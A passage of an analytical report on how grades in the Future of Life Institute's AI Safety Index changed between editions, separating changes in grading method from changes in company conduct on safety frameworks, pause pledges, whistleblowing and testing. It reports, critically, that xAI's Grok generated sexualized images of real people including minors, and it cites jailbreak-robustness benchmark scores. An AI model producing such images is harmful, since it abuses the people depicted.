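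- A reviewer comment: a reviewer, or FLI on the panel's behalf, cited the act.
- Stable indicators: FLI had not changed the indicators in that domain.
- No common shift: the other companies' grades in the domain did not mostly move the same way.

Each test helps rule out one other cause of a grade change. For instance, something a company did before the earlier cutoff should already have counted in the earlier grade, and if most companies' grades rose together, the panel or the evidence may have changed. Passing all five tests doesn't prove that the company's action changed its grade, because reviewers weigh many things at once.

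The tests can also miss real changes, because FLI publishes only some of the reviewers' comments and because improvement by every company in the same half-year would look like more generous grading. A grade change that passes the tests shows only that reviewers probably responded to what the company did, which may or may not have made its AI safer.

### The first frameworks from Meta and xAI

The clearest case is in Safety Frameworks. All six companies in the first edition had signed the Seoul commitments, promising to develop a framework with thresholds for unacceptable risk and conditions for pausing development. By the November 2024 cutoff, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one, and the Future of Life Institute wrote that reviewers could assess only those three. Meta, xAI and Z.ai each scored 0.35.

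Meta and xAI published frameworks over the following year, and Z.ai did not. The next table compares the December 2024 scores with the letter grades from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scorecard. The last column gives the smallest and largest gains possible given those grades.

| Company | Published framework, November 2024 | Score, December 2024 | Published framework, November 2025 | Grade, December 2025 | Gain |
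|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 1.67 | Yes | C+ | 0.63 to 1.03 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 0.90 | Yes | C+ | 1.40 to 1.80 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 0.80 | Yes | C+ | 1.50 to 1.90 |
| Meta | No | 0.35 | Yes | D+ | 0.95 to 1.35 |
| xAI | No | 0.35 | Yes | D+ | 0.95 to 1.35 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.35 | No | D- | 0.35 to 0.65 |

Meta and xAI each published a framework on a known date, and their grades rose in the matching domain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited this in its December 2025 highlights, saying each company had "formalized and published" its framework. But FLI had redesigned the indicators in July 2025, and all six companies gained. Z.ai gained at least a third of a letter without publishing anything, so Meta's whole gain of about a letter should not be attributed to its framework.

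Comparing the other companies with Z.ai avoids much of this problem. Z.ai started from the same score as Meta and xAI, and in December 2025 the panel graded all three companies on the same indicators. If a new panel or scheme raised all three scores equally, subtracting Z.ai's gain from Meta's removes that effect. Going by the letter cutoffs, Meta's score rose by between 0.3 and 1.0 more than Z.ai's.

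Meta's framework added an estimated 0.05 to 0.17 of a point to its overall score, or between 11% and 37% of the company's 0.45-point rise over the same period. The estimate for xAI, which received the same letter grade, is also 0.05 to 0.17, out of a total gain of 0.42.

The December 2024 scores are a rough check on this estimate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks then, but reviewers found them too vague for outsiders to judge whether they would work. The two companies scored about half a point higher in the domain than the three companies with no framework, or about 0.08 overall. In both editions, then, publishing a basic framework seems to have added roughly a tenth of a point to a company's overall score.

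The credit xAI received for publishing its framework seems reasonable. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report, the framework has numerical thresholds for some risks, but it doesn't specify who decides whether to release a model or which safeguards apply once a model crosses a threshold. One reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Publishing the framework is still a change in conduct, because it commits xAI to something outsiders can criticize, but it is a much smaller change than adopting a working procedure for stopping a dangerous release.

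### Why Z.ai's grade rose too

If Z.ai earned its gain by doing something new, subtracting that gain understates the value of Meta's framework. Z.ai's score had fallen to 0 in July 2025, so its entire rise to a D- happened in the second half of that year.

Z.ai had signed general safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry, but that doesn't explain why it did better than DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had signed the same commitments and both got an F in December 2025. Reviewers may have given all three companies a little credit for signing. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that companies without a framework had received credit only for signing such documents, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

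Z.ai's safety staff are a better explanation. FLI's July 2026 grading sheet lists a "Safety Center" at Z.ai with more than ten technical employees working on product safety, including jailbreak prevention. FLI wrote that reviewers had slightly raised Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's framework grades because the companies had dedicated safety teams. Alibaba Cloud went from an F to a D- in that edition. Reviewers may have given Z.ai the same credit half a year earlier because Z.ai, unlike Alibaba Cloud, had answered the company survey.

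Z.ai may also have had an unpublished framework. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to "establish and publish" a basic safety framework, but it advised Z.ai to "publicize the full safety framework". This wording suggests that Z.ai had told FLI about an internal framework, though FLI may have just phrased the same advice in two ways. If Z.ai did have one, the gap between Z.ai and Meta measures what a company gains by publishing a framework rather than by having one.

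We can avoid this problem by comparing Meta with DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud instead. Both got an F, so Meta's framework score was between 0.6 and 1.7 points higher than theirs, which adds 0.10 to 0.28 to its overall score. But neither company was in the first edition, so we don't know whether reviewers would have given them the same score as Meta before Meta had a framework.

### What the new indicators do to the comparison

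Subtracting Z.ai's gain removes the effect of the new indicators only if they affected both companies equally, and they probably didn't. The new indicators concern the details of a framework, such as how a company models risks and who must approve a release, so they could change the grade of a company that has published a framework while barely affecting the grade of one that hasn't.

The gains of OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that the new scheme, or the panel that applied it, was more lenient toward published frameworks. Both companies had frameworks from the start, yet they gained more than Meta did by publishing its first. They had also revised their frameworks, so some of their gains may be deserved. But OpenAI's April 2025 revision was weaker in at least one respect. OpenAI had previously promised to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In the new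 version, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The estimate of 0.05 to 0.17 therefore applies to a first framework graded in December 2025 under SaferAI's scheme. A first framework could have been worth less under the 2024 indicators, because reviewers were harsher on frameworks in general then. But Meta might have earned extra credit under the old indicator on conditional pauses, since its 2025 framework included a rule to stop developing any model that reached the highest risk threshold.

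### New frameworks in July 2026

The July 2026 edition is a better test because the four indicators in Safety Frameworks stayed the same and the grades did not all move in the same direction. Three companies had revised their frameworks since the previous cutoff, while the others had published nothing new. The dates in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet.

| Company | Latest framework | New since November 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
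|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026; Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Yes | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 7 April 2026 | Yes | D+ | C- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | No | C+ | C+ |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | No | D+ | D |
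| Z.ai | None | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | No | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | None | No | F | F |

Letter grades changed for all three companies that published a new framework, compared with two of the five that did not. This is some evidence that reviewers responded to the new documents. But the other two changes, a one-letter drop for xAI and a one-letter rise for Alibaba Cloud, show that a change of a single letter can easily have another cause.

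Meta's rise from a D+ to a C- passes all five tests. Meta published its new framework between the cutoffs, and reviewers praised its "strong threat modeling", meaning its analysis of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta had also added loss of control as a risk category, made two named executives responsible for the process, and promised to publish a risk assessment report with each major release. The new framework can explain only part of Meta's improvement that summer. A rise from a D+ to a C- is less than 0.7 points, so the domain contributed less than 0.12 points to an overall gain of 0.22.

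Meta also weakened its promises in the same document. At the highest risk threshold, it changed the instruction from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". At the threshold below that, it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". These are also changes in conduct, but they go in the opposite direction from the change in Meta's grade.

### Anthropic's weaker pledge and higher grade

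Anthropic made a similar trade. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matches safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. In version 1.0 (2023), Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for those models' risk level. The pledge made no exception based on what competitors did.

Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Under the new pledge, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the company will hold back its models where necessary, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". If Anthropic concludes that a rival has caught up, the pledge no longer requires it to hold back a model, however dangerous that model may be.

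Anthropic can also now justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk other companies already pose. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can decide. Anthropic also separated the safeguards it promises for itself from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry, and turned some firm commitments into public goals.

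Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on several developers. If only the most careful company stops, the less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. This argument has some merit, since one company's pause doesn't stop the others, but every company can make it. Reviewers noted that all the developers now allow themselves to be less strict when competitors are, and none will stop if each waits for the others. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In its conclusion, FLI wrote that the weakened pledges of the four leading companies troubled the panel most.

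Nevertheless, Anthropic's grade in Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. Reviewers considered its framework the most detailed of all and praised its "definitions, thresholds, risk tiers, and threat modeling". Much of that detail was new:

- Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering how its models could cause harm, what its tests found, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains.
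- An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has redacted significant parts of it.
- About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were good.
- In a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic set two risk tiers for each of four dangers, including cyberattacks, which the RSP leaves out.

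Some of these changes may be responses to new laws. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic counts harm as large-scale if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, which closely follows the definition in California's SB 53. A change made to comply with a law is still a change in what the company did, but the law may partly explain the higher grade.

The grading scale helps explain why the added detail could outweigh the weaker pledge. On FLI's Safety Frameworks sheet, a B requires a robust framework that covers the main risks "with defined thresholds and oversight", and a C is for a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance. The scale does not mention pausing. FLI described the history of Anthropic's pause pledge on the sheet for a different domain, Existential Safety. The Safety Frameworks sheet notes Anthropic's move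 away from firm commitments in a row about company culture, alongside notes on reporting channels and safety teams.

Suppose reviewers weight the four indicators equally, and the weaker pledge lowers Anthropic's grade on Risk Treatment, the indicator for safeguards, by a full letter. Suppose also that the new detail raises its grade on each of the other three by two steps, or 0.7 points.

- Change in the domain score = (3 × 0.7 − 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.275

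A company that started with a C+ and a score of at least 2.43 would then get a B-, even though reviewers had marked it down heavily for the pledge. Averaging across reviewers can also hide a large markdown. If one of four reviewers lowered Anthropic's grade by a full letter and the other three raised it by 0.4 each, its score would rise by 0.05.

Anthropic's rise passes the five tests as a response to its more detailed framework. Its weaker pledge doesn't pass them, because no corresponding grade fell. Anthropic also rose from a D to a D+ in Existential Safety, even though the reviewers in that domain had both the old and new pledges. The weaker pledge may have kept both grades lower than they would otherwise have been, but nobody could tell that from the grades alone. The pledge itself is better evidence than the B- of whether Anthropic would stop building a dangerous model.

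A more detailed framework doesn't always raise a company's grade. Google DeepMind extended the part of its framework that deals with models escaping human control, but its grade fell from a C+ to a C. Its promise to pause had become weaker with each version. In the first version, the company wrote that it "would put on hold" further development or deployment. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so, and in version 3.0 it removed the promise. The promise was therefore already gone before the April 2026 update, version 3.1.

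Reviewers also complained that Google DeepMind had not made clear who decides whether a model is safe enough and had not provided for audits. These complaints suggest that the reviewers cared about accountability, which Anthropic had strengthened. They also fit the definition of a C, which mentions a lack of governance detail. But FLI's report doesn't identify anything in the new version that made accountability worse, so the lower grade is weak evidence that Google DeepMind's conduct deteriorated.

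### OpenAI's whistleblowing policy

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy was a change in conduct. Hardin's July 2025 press release listed the policy as one reason OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind. OpenAI's governance score had risen from 1.43 to a C-, so the whole domain added at most 0.10 to its overall score. The policy may have added more than that if reviewers also lowered the grade over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model. FLI had also just increased the number of whistleblowing indicators from one to three, so the rise fails the test of stable indicators.

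A bigger difficulty is that the date OpenAI posted the policy shows when it disclosed the rules, but not whether it changed them. Posting the rules gave no one a new right if they already applied to employees, but if OpenAI wrote or improved them in order to publish them, its conduct changed as well. Finding out would require comparing the published policy with the earlier internal rules.

Publishing a policy can also change what a company does later. Employees can quote it to their managers, and journalists can point out when the company breaks it, which makes the policy harder to ignore. This is a good reason to give credit for publication, but the benefit depends on whether OpenAI follows its policy, and a grade given soon after publication can't reflect that.

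FLI's three whistleblowing indicators separate these questions fairly well, although only the one on a company's track record is directly about conduct. The July 2026 findings of the Future of Life Institute differ for each:

- OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies of the nine that had published a policy.
- Reviewers praised the companies that had shared their rules for offering several ways to report a concern, including anonymously, and for some protection against retaliation. But even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company investigates reports and checks that the system works.
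- Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were not consistent with their policies. In OpenAI's case, they referred to an alleged firing.

Reviewers combine all this into one governance grade, so a company can gain for its published policy and lose for its record. OpenAI's governance grade fell from a C+ to a C in July 2026, while its policy remained public. The alleged firing may have contributed, but five of the eight companies graded in both editions lost at least one letter in this domain, so the fall fails the common-shift test. The published policy is good evidence that OpenAI became more open, but to tell whether its employees became safer, we would need to know how many of them reported concerns, what OpenAI did in response and whether those who did kept their jobs.

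### SaferAI's ratings as a check

SaferAI also rates companies' safety frameworks, which provides a useful check on FLI's grades in that domain. If Anthropic's or Meta's SaferAI rating also rose after the new framework came out, a change in FLI's panel is a less likely explanation for the higher grade. If the SaferAI rating stayed the same or fell, the FLI reviewers may have been unusually generous. This check works only for the direction of each change, because SaferAI's scores don't correspond to particular FLI letter grades.

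SaferAI's ratings are only partly independent of FLI's grades, however, because FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though not its scores. Comparing the two can therefore reveal a problem with how FLI's reviewers judged the evidence, but both organizations could make the same mistake if SaferAI overlooked a document or left something important out of its rating scheme.

If SaferAI also rated Anthropic's new policy higher, that would support the view that the text is more thorough. It would not show whether reviewers gave enough weight to the loss of the pause pledge, because FLI's panel used the same scheme as SaferAI, and that scheme has no separate indicator for such pledges.

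The FLI index was more independent of SaferAI's ratings in its first edition. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based its 2024 framework indicators on work by two other research organizations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and METR, and described SaferAI's ratings only as a related project. Agreement between SaferAI and FLI about a company is therefore stronger evidence in 2024 than in 2026.

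SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, after FLI's cutoff of 3 June, so a difference between its ratings and FLI's grades could reflect something a company published in between. SaferAI rates published frameworks, so its ratings can't help explain why Z.ai, which had not published one, received a D-.

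## Two grade changes taken apart step by step

OpenAI's grade rose by 0.78 in July 2025, the largest rise in the series. xAI's fell by 0.52 in July 2026, and only DeepSeek's has fallen further in one edition. The change in each domain gets one of three verdicts: the company's conduct probably caused it, FLI's method probably caused it, or the published material can't settle the question. Method means the indicators, the evidence and the graders. A company's decision to answer or ignore the survey also counts as method, because it changes what reviewers read but not the company's safety work.

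### OpenAI's rise in July 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published domain scores in both its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and its July 2025 report, so we can calculate OpenAI's gain in each domain exactly.

| Domain | OpenAI, December 2024 | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI's change | Anthropic's change | Google DeepMind's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.10 | 2.20 | +0.10 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
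| Current Harms | 1.68 | 3.00 | +1.32 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.90 | 2.00 | +1.10 | +0.48 | +0.70 |
| Existential Safety | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.26 | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.43 | 1.70 | +0.27 | +1.28 | −0.68 |
| Information Sharing | 0.88 | 3.00 | +2.12 | +2.07 | +1.87 |
| Sum of the six | 7.92 | 12.57 | +4.65 | +3.06 | +1.26 |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best companies to compare OpenAI with. All three already had safety frameworks in 2024 and tested their models for dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer the survey in July 2025. If all three scores moved together in a domain, the cause is probably not something only OpenAI did.

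OpenAI gained most in Information Sharing, in the same edition that it switched from declining the survey to answering it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gained 1.97 on average without answering, so only 0.15 of OpenAI's gain is left for anything it did differently, including answering the survey. That 0.15 adds about 0.03 to its overall score.

Reviewers also praised OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use and its model specification, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had published the first version of the specification in May 2024, half a year before the cutoff for the Index's first edition, but that edition had no indicator for it. So some of the credit OpenAI received in July 2025 was for something it had already been doing.

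FLI had also moved lobbying, for which reviewers criticized OpenAI in both editions, from this domain to Governance & Accountability. Adding the two domains together removes most of the effect of that move. OpenAI gained 2.39 points across the two domains, and the other two companies gained an average of 2.27. The change in method probably caused the gain, but all three companies may have become more open in the same seven months, and comparing them with one another can't rule that out.

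OpenAI's Current Harms score rose by 1.32 points, while the scores of Anthropic and Google DeepMind hardly changed. More generous grading is therefore a poor explanation, unless the graders were generous mainly to OpenAI. Either OpenAI's models had become safer or the new tests suited them better.

The new evidence was favorable to OpenAI. The July grading sheet includes results for six companies' models on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 0.98 out of 1. It also scored 0.98 on HarmBench, the test in the set that measures resistance to jailbreaking, compared with 0.92 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, 0.65 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.45 for xAI's Grok 3. In the first edition, OpenAI had done worst on jailbreaking, and the Future of Life Institute had described Google DeepMind's defenses as the most robust.

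OpenAI went from worst to best while Google DeepMind dropped well behind it. Both companies had new models, but a reversal this complete also suggests that the two sets of tests measure different things.

A change of tests could even account for the whole gain. FLI kept five of the nine indicators in this domain, dropped four and added three. Suppose that reviewers weighted them equally, that OpenAI's grades on the five kept indicators averaged 3.02 both times, and that it got an F on each of the four that FLI dropped. An average just below a B on the three new ones would then be enough:

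- December 2024: (5 × 3.02 + 4 × 0) ÷ 9 = 1.68
- July 2025: (5 × 3.02 + 3 × 2.96) ÷ 8 = 3.00

But this explanation works only if reviewers thought very poorly of OpenAI's performance on the dropped indicators. If it had averaged a D on them, it would have needed an A+ on all three new ones. Reviewers did note an incremental improvement in the robustness of OpenAI's models, so some of the gain may well come from better conduct, but we can't determine whether it does.

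The HarmBench score of o1-preview, the model FLI used for OpenAI in December 2024, would help a lot in explaining the higher grade. If o1-preview also scored near 0.98, the new tests probably raised the grade. If its score was closer to Grok 3's, OpenAI had made its models much harder to jailbreak.

**Safety Frameworks.** OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, between the two cutoffs. FLI credited it with a more robust approach to managing risk, and reviewers liked its commitment to publish evaluation results.

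But FLI had replaced all the indicators in this domain, and the people judging the frameworks may have changed too. FLI wrote that its scores differed from SaferAI's because of "the weightings applied by our review panel". That sounds as if SaferAI judged the documents and FLI's reviewers mainly decided how much each part should count.

Anthropic gained 0.48 points in this domain and Google DeepMind gained 0.70. If the new scheme helped OpenAI about as much, the other 0.4 to 0.6 of its 1.10-point gain is probably due to its new framework. That part of the gain reflects conduct in the sense that reviewers responded to something OpenAI did. It doesn't mean that OpenAI became more cautious, since the new framework also weakened an earlier promise. A SaferAI rating of OpenAI's earlier framework on the same four indicators would show how much the new text changed the score.

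**Governance & Accountability.** Adding lobbying to this domain split the companies into two groups. Anthropic and xAI, which reviewers credited with supporting SB 1047, each gained 1.28 points. Reviewers marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against safety rules. These three lost 0.12 points on average, although OpenAI gained 0.27.

OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy is the obvious reason it did better than the other two. According to the July report, OpenAI published it only after journalists had revealed restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The publication date is in neither the report's key findings nor Hardin's press release. If OpenAI posted the policy before 27 November 2024, the first edition should already have credited it, and the later credit would come from the new whistleblowing indicators. Without knowing the date or whether the rules themselves changed,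 we can't tell whether the later credit reflects a change at OpenAI or in the index.

OpenAI's Risk Assessment score barely changed, even though the evidence and the grading standard both did. In December 2024, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations. On the July 2025 grading sheet, it meant "moderate confidence with concerning gaps". A company could therefore make the same effort and get a lower grade because reviewers doubted that its tests would catch a dangerous capability in time. OpenAI was the only company whose score rose. xAI's stayed at 0, and the other four fell.

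Testing of OpenAI's models had improved in one way and worsened in another. Five outside organizations, including the British and American government institutes, tested o3 before its release. For o1-preview, FLI had named only METR, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and a group of invited experts. FLI had also listed studies in which human experts used o1-preview or judged its answers on biological threats. Reviewers had praised those studies, but FLI listed none like them for o3.

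The survey also had mixed effects in this domain. FLI credited OpenAI with sharing more about its outside testing. But OpenAI also disclosed that its evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed its approval to publish, and reviewers cited such agreements as a reason outside tests offered limited assurance. The verdict is undecidable because there were so many influences and the gain was only 0.10, less than the 0.15 that one of two reviewers could have added by raising OpenAI's grade a single step.

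FLI said OpenAI's Existential Safety grade fell to an F because of the company's "deteriorating safety culture." One reviewer wrote that OpenAI had lost most of its safety researchers. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind each dropped a letter too, and both lost more points than OpenAI. Anthropic lost more than twice as many as OpenAI, although a reviewer called its research on deceptive models world-leading.

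The December 2024 report had already criticized OpenAI for disbanding safety teams. More researchers may have left after that, which would be a real change for the worse. But the grades of the three strongest companies fell at the same time, so a change in the grading method is the more likely cause of the drop.

| Domain | Contribution to OpenAI's overall gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | +0.35 | Probably method |
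| Current Harms | +0.22 | Undecidable |
| Safety Frameworks | +0.18 | Method for about half, conduct for the rest |
| Governance & Accountability | +0.05 | Undecidable |
| Risk Assessment | +0.02 | Undecidable |
| Existential Safety | −0.04 | Probably method |

Changes in the grading method probably account for about 0.4 of the 0.78-point change in OpenAI's grade, and changes in the company's conduct for up to 0.1. Nearly 0.3 points remain unexplained, mostly in Current Harms.

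### Why Google DeepMind lost second place

Hardin's headline that Google DeepMind "falls behind" OpenAI is correct about the ranking, but readers could take it to mean that DeepMind's grade fell. DeepMind's score rose from 1.55 to 1.76. It was 0.23 ahead of OpenAI in December 2024 and about a third of a point behind in July 2025, because OpenAI gained much more. The next table shows where OpenAI gained.

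| Domain | Points OpenAI gained on Google DeepMind | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | 1.32 | 39% |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.95 | 28% |
| Risk Assessment | 0.40 | 12% |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.40 | 12% |
| Information Sharing | 0.25 | 7% |
| Existential Safety | 0.07 | 2% |
| Total | 3.39 | 100% |

These figures don't fit FLI's explanation very well. The whistleblower policy cited in the press release falls under Governance & Accountability, which did matter a lot. But the other reasons cited, transparency and the survey answers, count mostly under Information Sharing, where OpenAI gained little on its rival.

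The Future of Life Institute's web page for the edition lists more reasons for OpenAI's second place than the press release does, including OpenAI's safety framework and its tests of models without safeguards. Neither gives Current Harms as a reason, although that domain contributed most.

OpenAI would very likely have taken second place even without credit for participating in the survey. Participation was one of six indicators in its domain. Assuming equal weights, moving from an F to an A+ on that indicator would have added 0.72 to the domain score and 0.12 to the overall score, well short of OpenAI's lead over third place.

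Google DeepMind also lost points of its own in three domains. Its largest loss, 0.68, was in Governance & Accountability, where lobbying now counted against it. FLI advised the company to improve coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team, which suggests reviewers saw a conflict between the two. The reviewers also raised past cases of retaliation against employees. If these cases and the lobbying predate the first edition, the company's governance score fell without any new misconduct.

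The 0.30 drop in Risk Assessment looks more like a response to something the company did. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google DeepMind had described outside testers who had several weeks of access and could turn off the safety filters. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it mentioned outside testers but gave no details. Google regarded that release as a preview and promised a full technical report later. The company had therefore disclosed less about its testing by the cutoff, though it may not have done less of it.

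OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have tied if OpenAI's Current Harms score and Google DeepMind's governance score had both stayed at their December value of 1.68. OpenAI's lead therefore depended on two score changes that FLI's new indicators may have caused.

### xAI's fall in July 2026

xAI's fall is harder to take apart. The scorecards for both editions give only letters for the domains, so we have to work with ranges. The overall score fell by 0.52, which is 3.12 points summed over the six domains. The other seven companies graded in both editions lost 0.11 on average, so a common shift of that size would explain only about a fifth of xAI's fall.

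The grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scorecard and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in xAI's score | Companies that fell, of eight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- | Down by less than 0.6 | 6 | Probably method |
| Current Harms | F | F | Less than 0.7 either way | 2 | Undecidable |
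| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D | Down by less than 0.7 | 2 | Undecidable |
| Existential Safety | F | F | Less than 0.7 either way | 0 | Undecidable |
| Governance & Accountability | D | F | Down by 0.3 to 1.3 | 5 | Probably method |
| Information Sharing | C | D | Down by 0.7 to 1.3 | 6 | Probably method |

Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing together lost between 1.0 and 2.6 of the 3.12 points, so the other four domains together lost between 0.5 and 2.1.

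xAI's failure to answer the survey could have lowered its grades in several domains, because the questions range from whistleblowing to safety teams. xAI's letter did fall in four domains. But it already had an F in the other two, so its letter fell everywhere it could. Almost any cause would have produced the same pattern.

Survey participation is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. With equal weights, going from an A+ to an F on it lowers the domain score by 0.43. xAI's score fell by at least 0.7, so something else must account for at least 0.27 of the drop, unless reviewers gave the survey extra weight.

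xAI may have received less credit for supporting SB 1047 than it had before. Reviewers praised the company for this in the first two editions, but in July 2026 they attributed the support to Elon Musk individually and described xAI as otherwise "largely silent on most policy questions." Musk's support for the 2024 bill had not changed, but it was two years old, and reviewers may have expected the company to do something more recent. Most other companies' grades in this domain also fell, and DeepSeek's fell as far as xAI's with no change in its survey participation. The index's grading method is the more likely cause of the drop, although a company that stays silent on policy for two years is partly responsible for its grade.

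**Governance & Accountability.** FLI's summary of this domain discusses the eight other companies but not xAI, so it gives no reason for xAI's F. The indicators were the same as in December, and grades fell for five of the eight companies. Three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, as does nearly half the survey. If reviewers relied on xAI's survey answers in December, the lack of answers this time could alone explain the lower grade. The drop probably comes from the grading method rather than a change at xAI, but a new whistleblowing case or a change in xAI's internal rules would overturn that conclusion.

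**Safety Frameworks.** FLI's July 2026 grading sheet dates xAI's framework to August 2025, but FLI also wrote in that report that xAI was among the companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers graded the same document in both editions. Only xAI's and Google DeepMind's grades fell in this domain, so a common shift could not explain xAI's lower grade, as it could in the two previous domains.

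A possible reason for the grade change is that FLI found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI in July 2026. FLI had not raised this in its December recommendations to the company. Either xAI's safety team had shrunk, which would be a serious change in conduct, or xAI had stopped telling FLI about it, which would only be a loss of evidence. We could tell which from the number of people who worked on safety at xAI at each cutoff.

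In Risk Assessment, reviewers complained about missing data on AI research, weak attempts to draw out the model's full abilities, and a "regressing Grok 4 model with concerning propensities". In December, FLI had already asked xAI for broader and more rigorous assessments, and for more testing before release than the company had allowed for Grok 4. The complaints may therefore not show that xAI's conduct got worse, although they read that way.

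xAI's grade fell by one letter, while those of Anthropic, OpenAI and all three Chinese companies fell by two or more. xAI may have tested its newer model less well, but the common shift is enough to explain a drop this small.

### The Grok images and the failing grade

The best-documented harm in xAI's record for this period involves sexualized images made with its chatbot, Grok. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok make these images from photographs of real people. The panel criticized xAI over reports of "mass generation of CSAM" (child sexual abuse material) and of users undressing people, including minors, in images.

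xAI's grade in Current Harms stayed the same after the images because it was already an F. Otherwise, we would expect a clear drop. The images came between the two evidence cutoffs and belong in that domain, where FLI had just added an indicator for major safety incidents, and reviewers cited them.

xAI had already received an F in December, before most of the images existed, so readers who see only the July 2026 scorecard may wrongly attribute the grade to them. The unchanged grade may also lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that nothing got worse between the two editions.

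An F means a score below 0.7, so the images and everything else in Current Harms can't have lowered the domain score by more than that. This would take less than 0.12 points off the overall score, which is under a quarter of xAI's fall. If the December score was only 0.2, the domain score could have fallen by at most 0.2.

Publishing the domain scores would solve only part of this problem, because F is the lowest grade reviewers can give. xAI's score in December was below 0.7, so at least one reviewer must have given it an F. Any reviewer who did could not lower that grade after the images appeared.

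The extreme case is xAI's Risk Assessment score, which was exactly 0 in both December 2024 and July 2025, so every reviewer who graded the domain gave it an F. Even if xAI had become less careful between those editions, its score could not have fallen.

The same incident would therefore lower a stronger company's score much more. Anthropic had a B- in Current Harms in July 2026, so it could lose at least 2.7 points there, or 0.45 points overall. FLI wants its grades to give companies a reason to behave better, but a company that already has an F can do further harm in that domain with little or no effect on its grade. Reviewers can still criticize it in the text of the report, which in xAI's case was far more informative than the letter. They also noted xAI's commitment to deploy AI for armed forces "without ideological constraints", which again belongs in a domain where its letter grade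 couldn't fall.

The overall F is different, because xAI missed a D- by only 0.05. If it had answered the survey, and reviewers had given it an A+ for doing so and weighted the ten indicators equally, its overall score would have been about 0.72, a D-. FLI pointed out that the three failing companies came from the United States, China and Europe, and concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. xAI was the American company in that group, and its F may have depended on its failure to answer the survey.

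The three domains in which method is the likely cause account for at least 1.0 of the 3.12 points xAI lost, and possibly for all of them. That leaves up to about two thirds of the fall unexplained. The domain scores behind xAI's letter grades in the two editions would narrow this range most, especially the scores for Current Harms. A fall there from 0.6 to 0 would suggest that the panel had responded to the images. If the score was already close to 0 in December, even the exact figures couldn't show whether the panel had responded.

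## How other indexes keep editions comparable

Large parts of OpenAI's rise and xAI's fall remain unexplained because FLI changed several things at once and published too little to separate their effects. Publishers of other indexes have had the same problem. Some keep the indicators fixed or rescore earlier years with the new method. Others measure how strict each reviewer is, or compare editions only on what they have in common. FLI could use all of these techniques, and the easiest would take no extra grading.

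### Fixed indicators and fixed companies

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on how much they disclose. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. The researchers used the same 100 in 2023 and 2024 and changed them for 2025, when the average score fell from 58 to 41.

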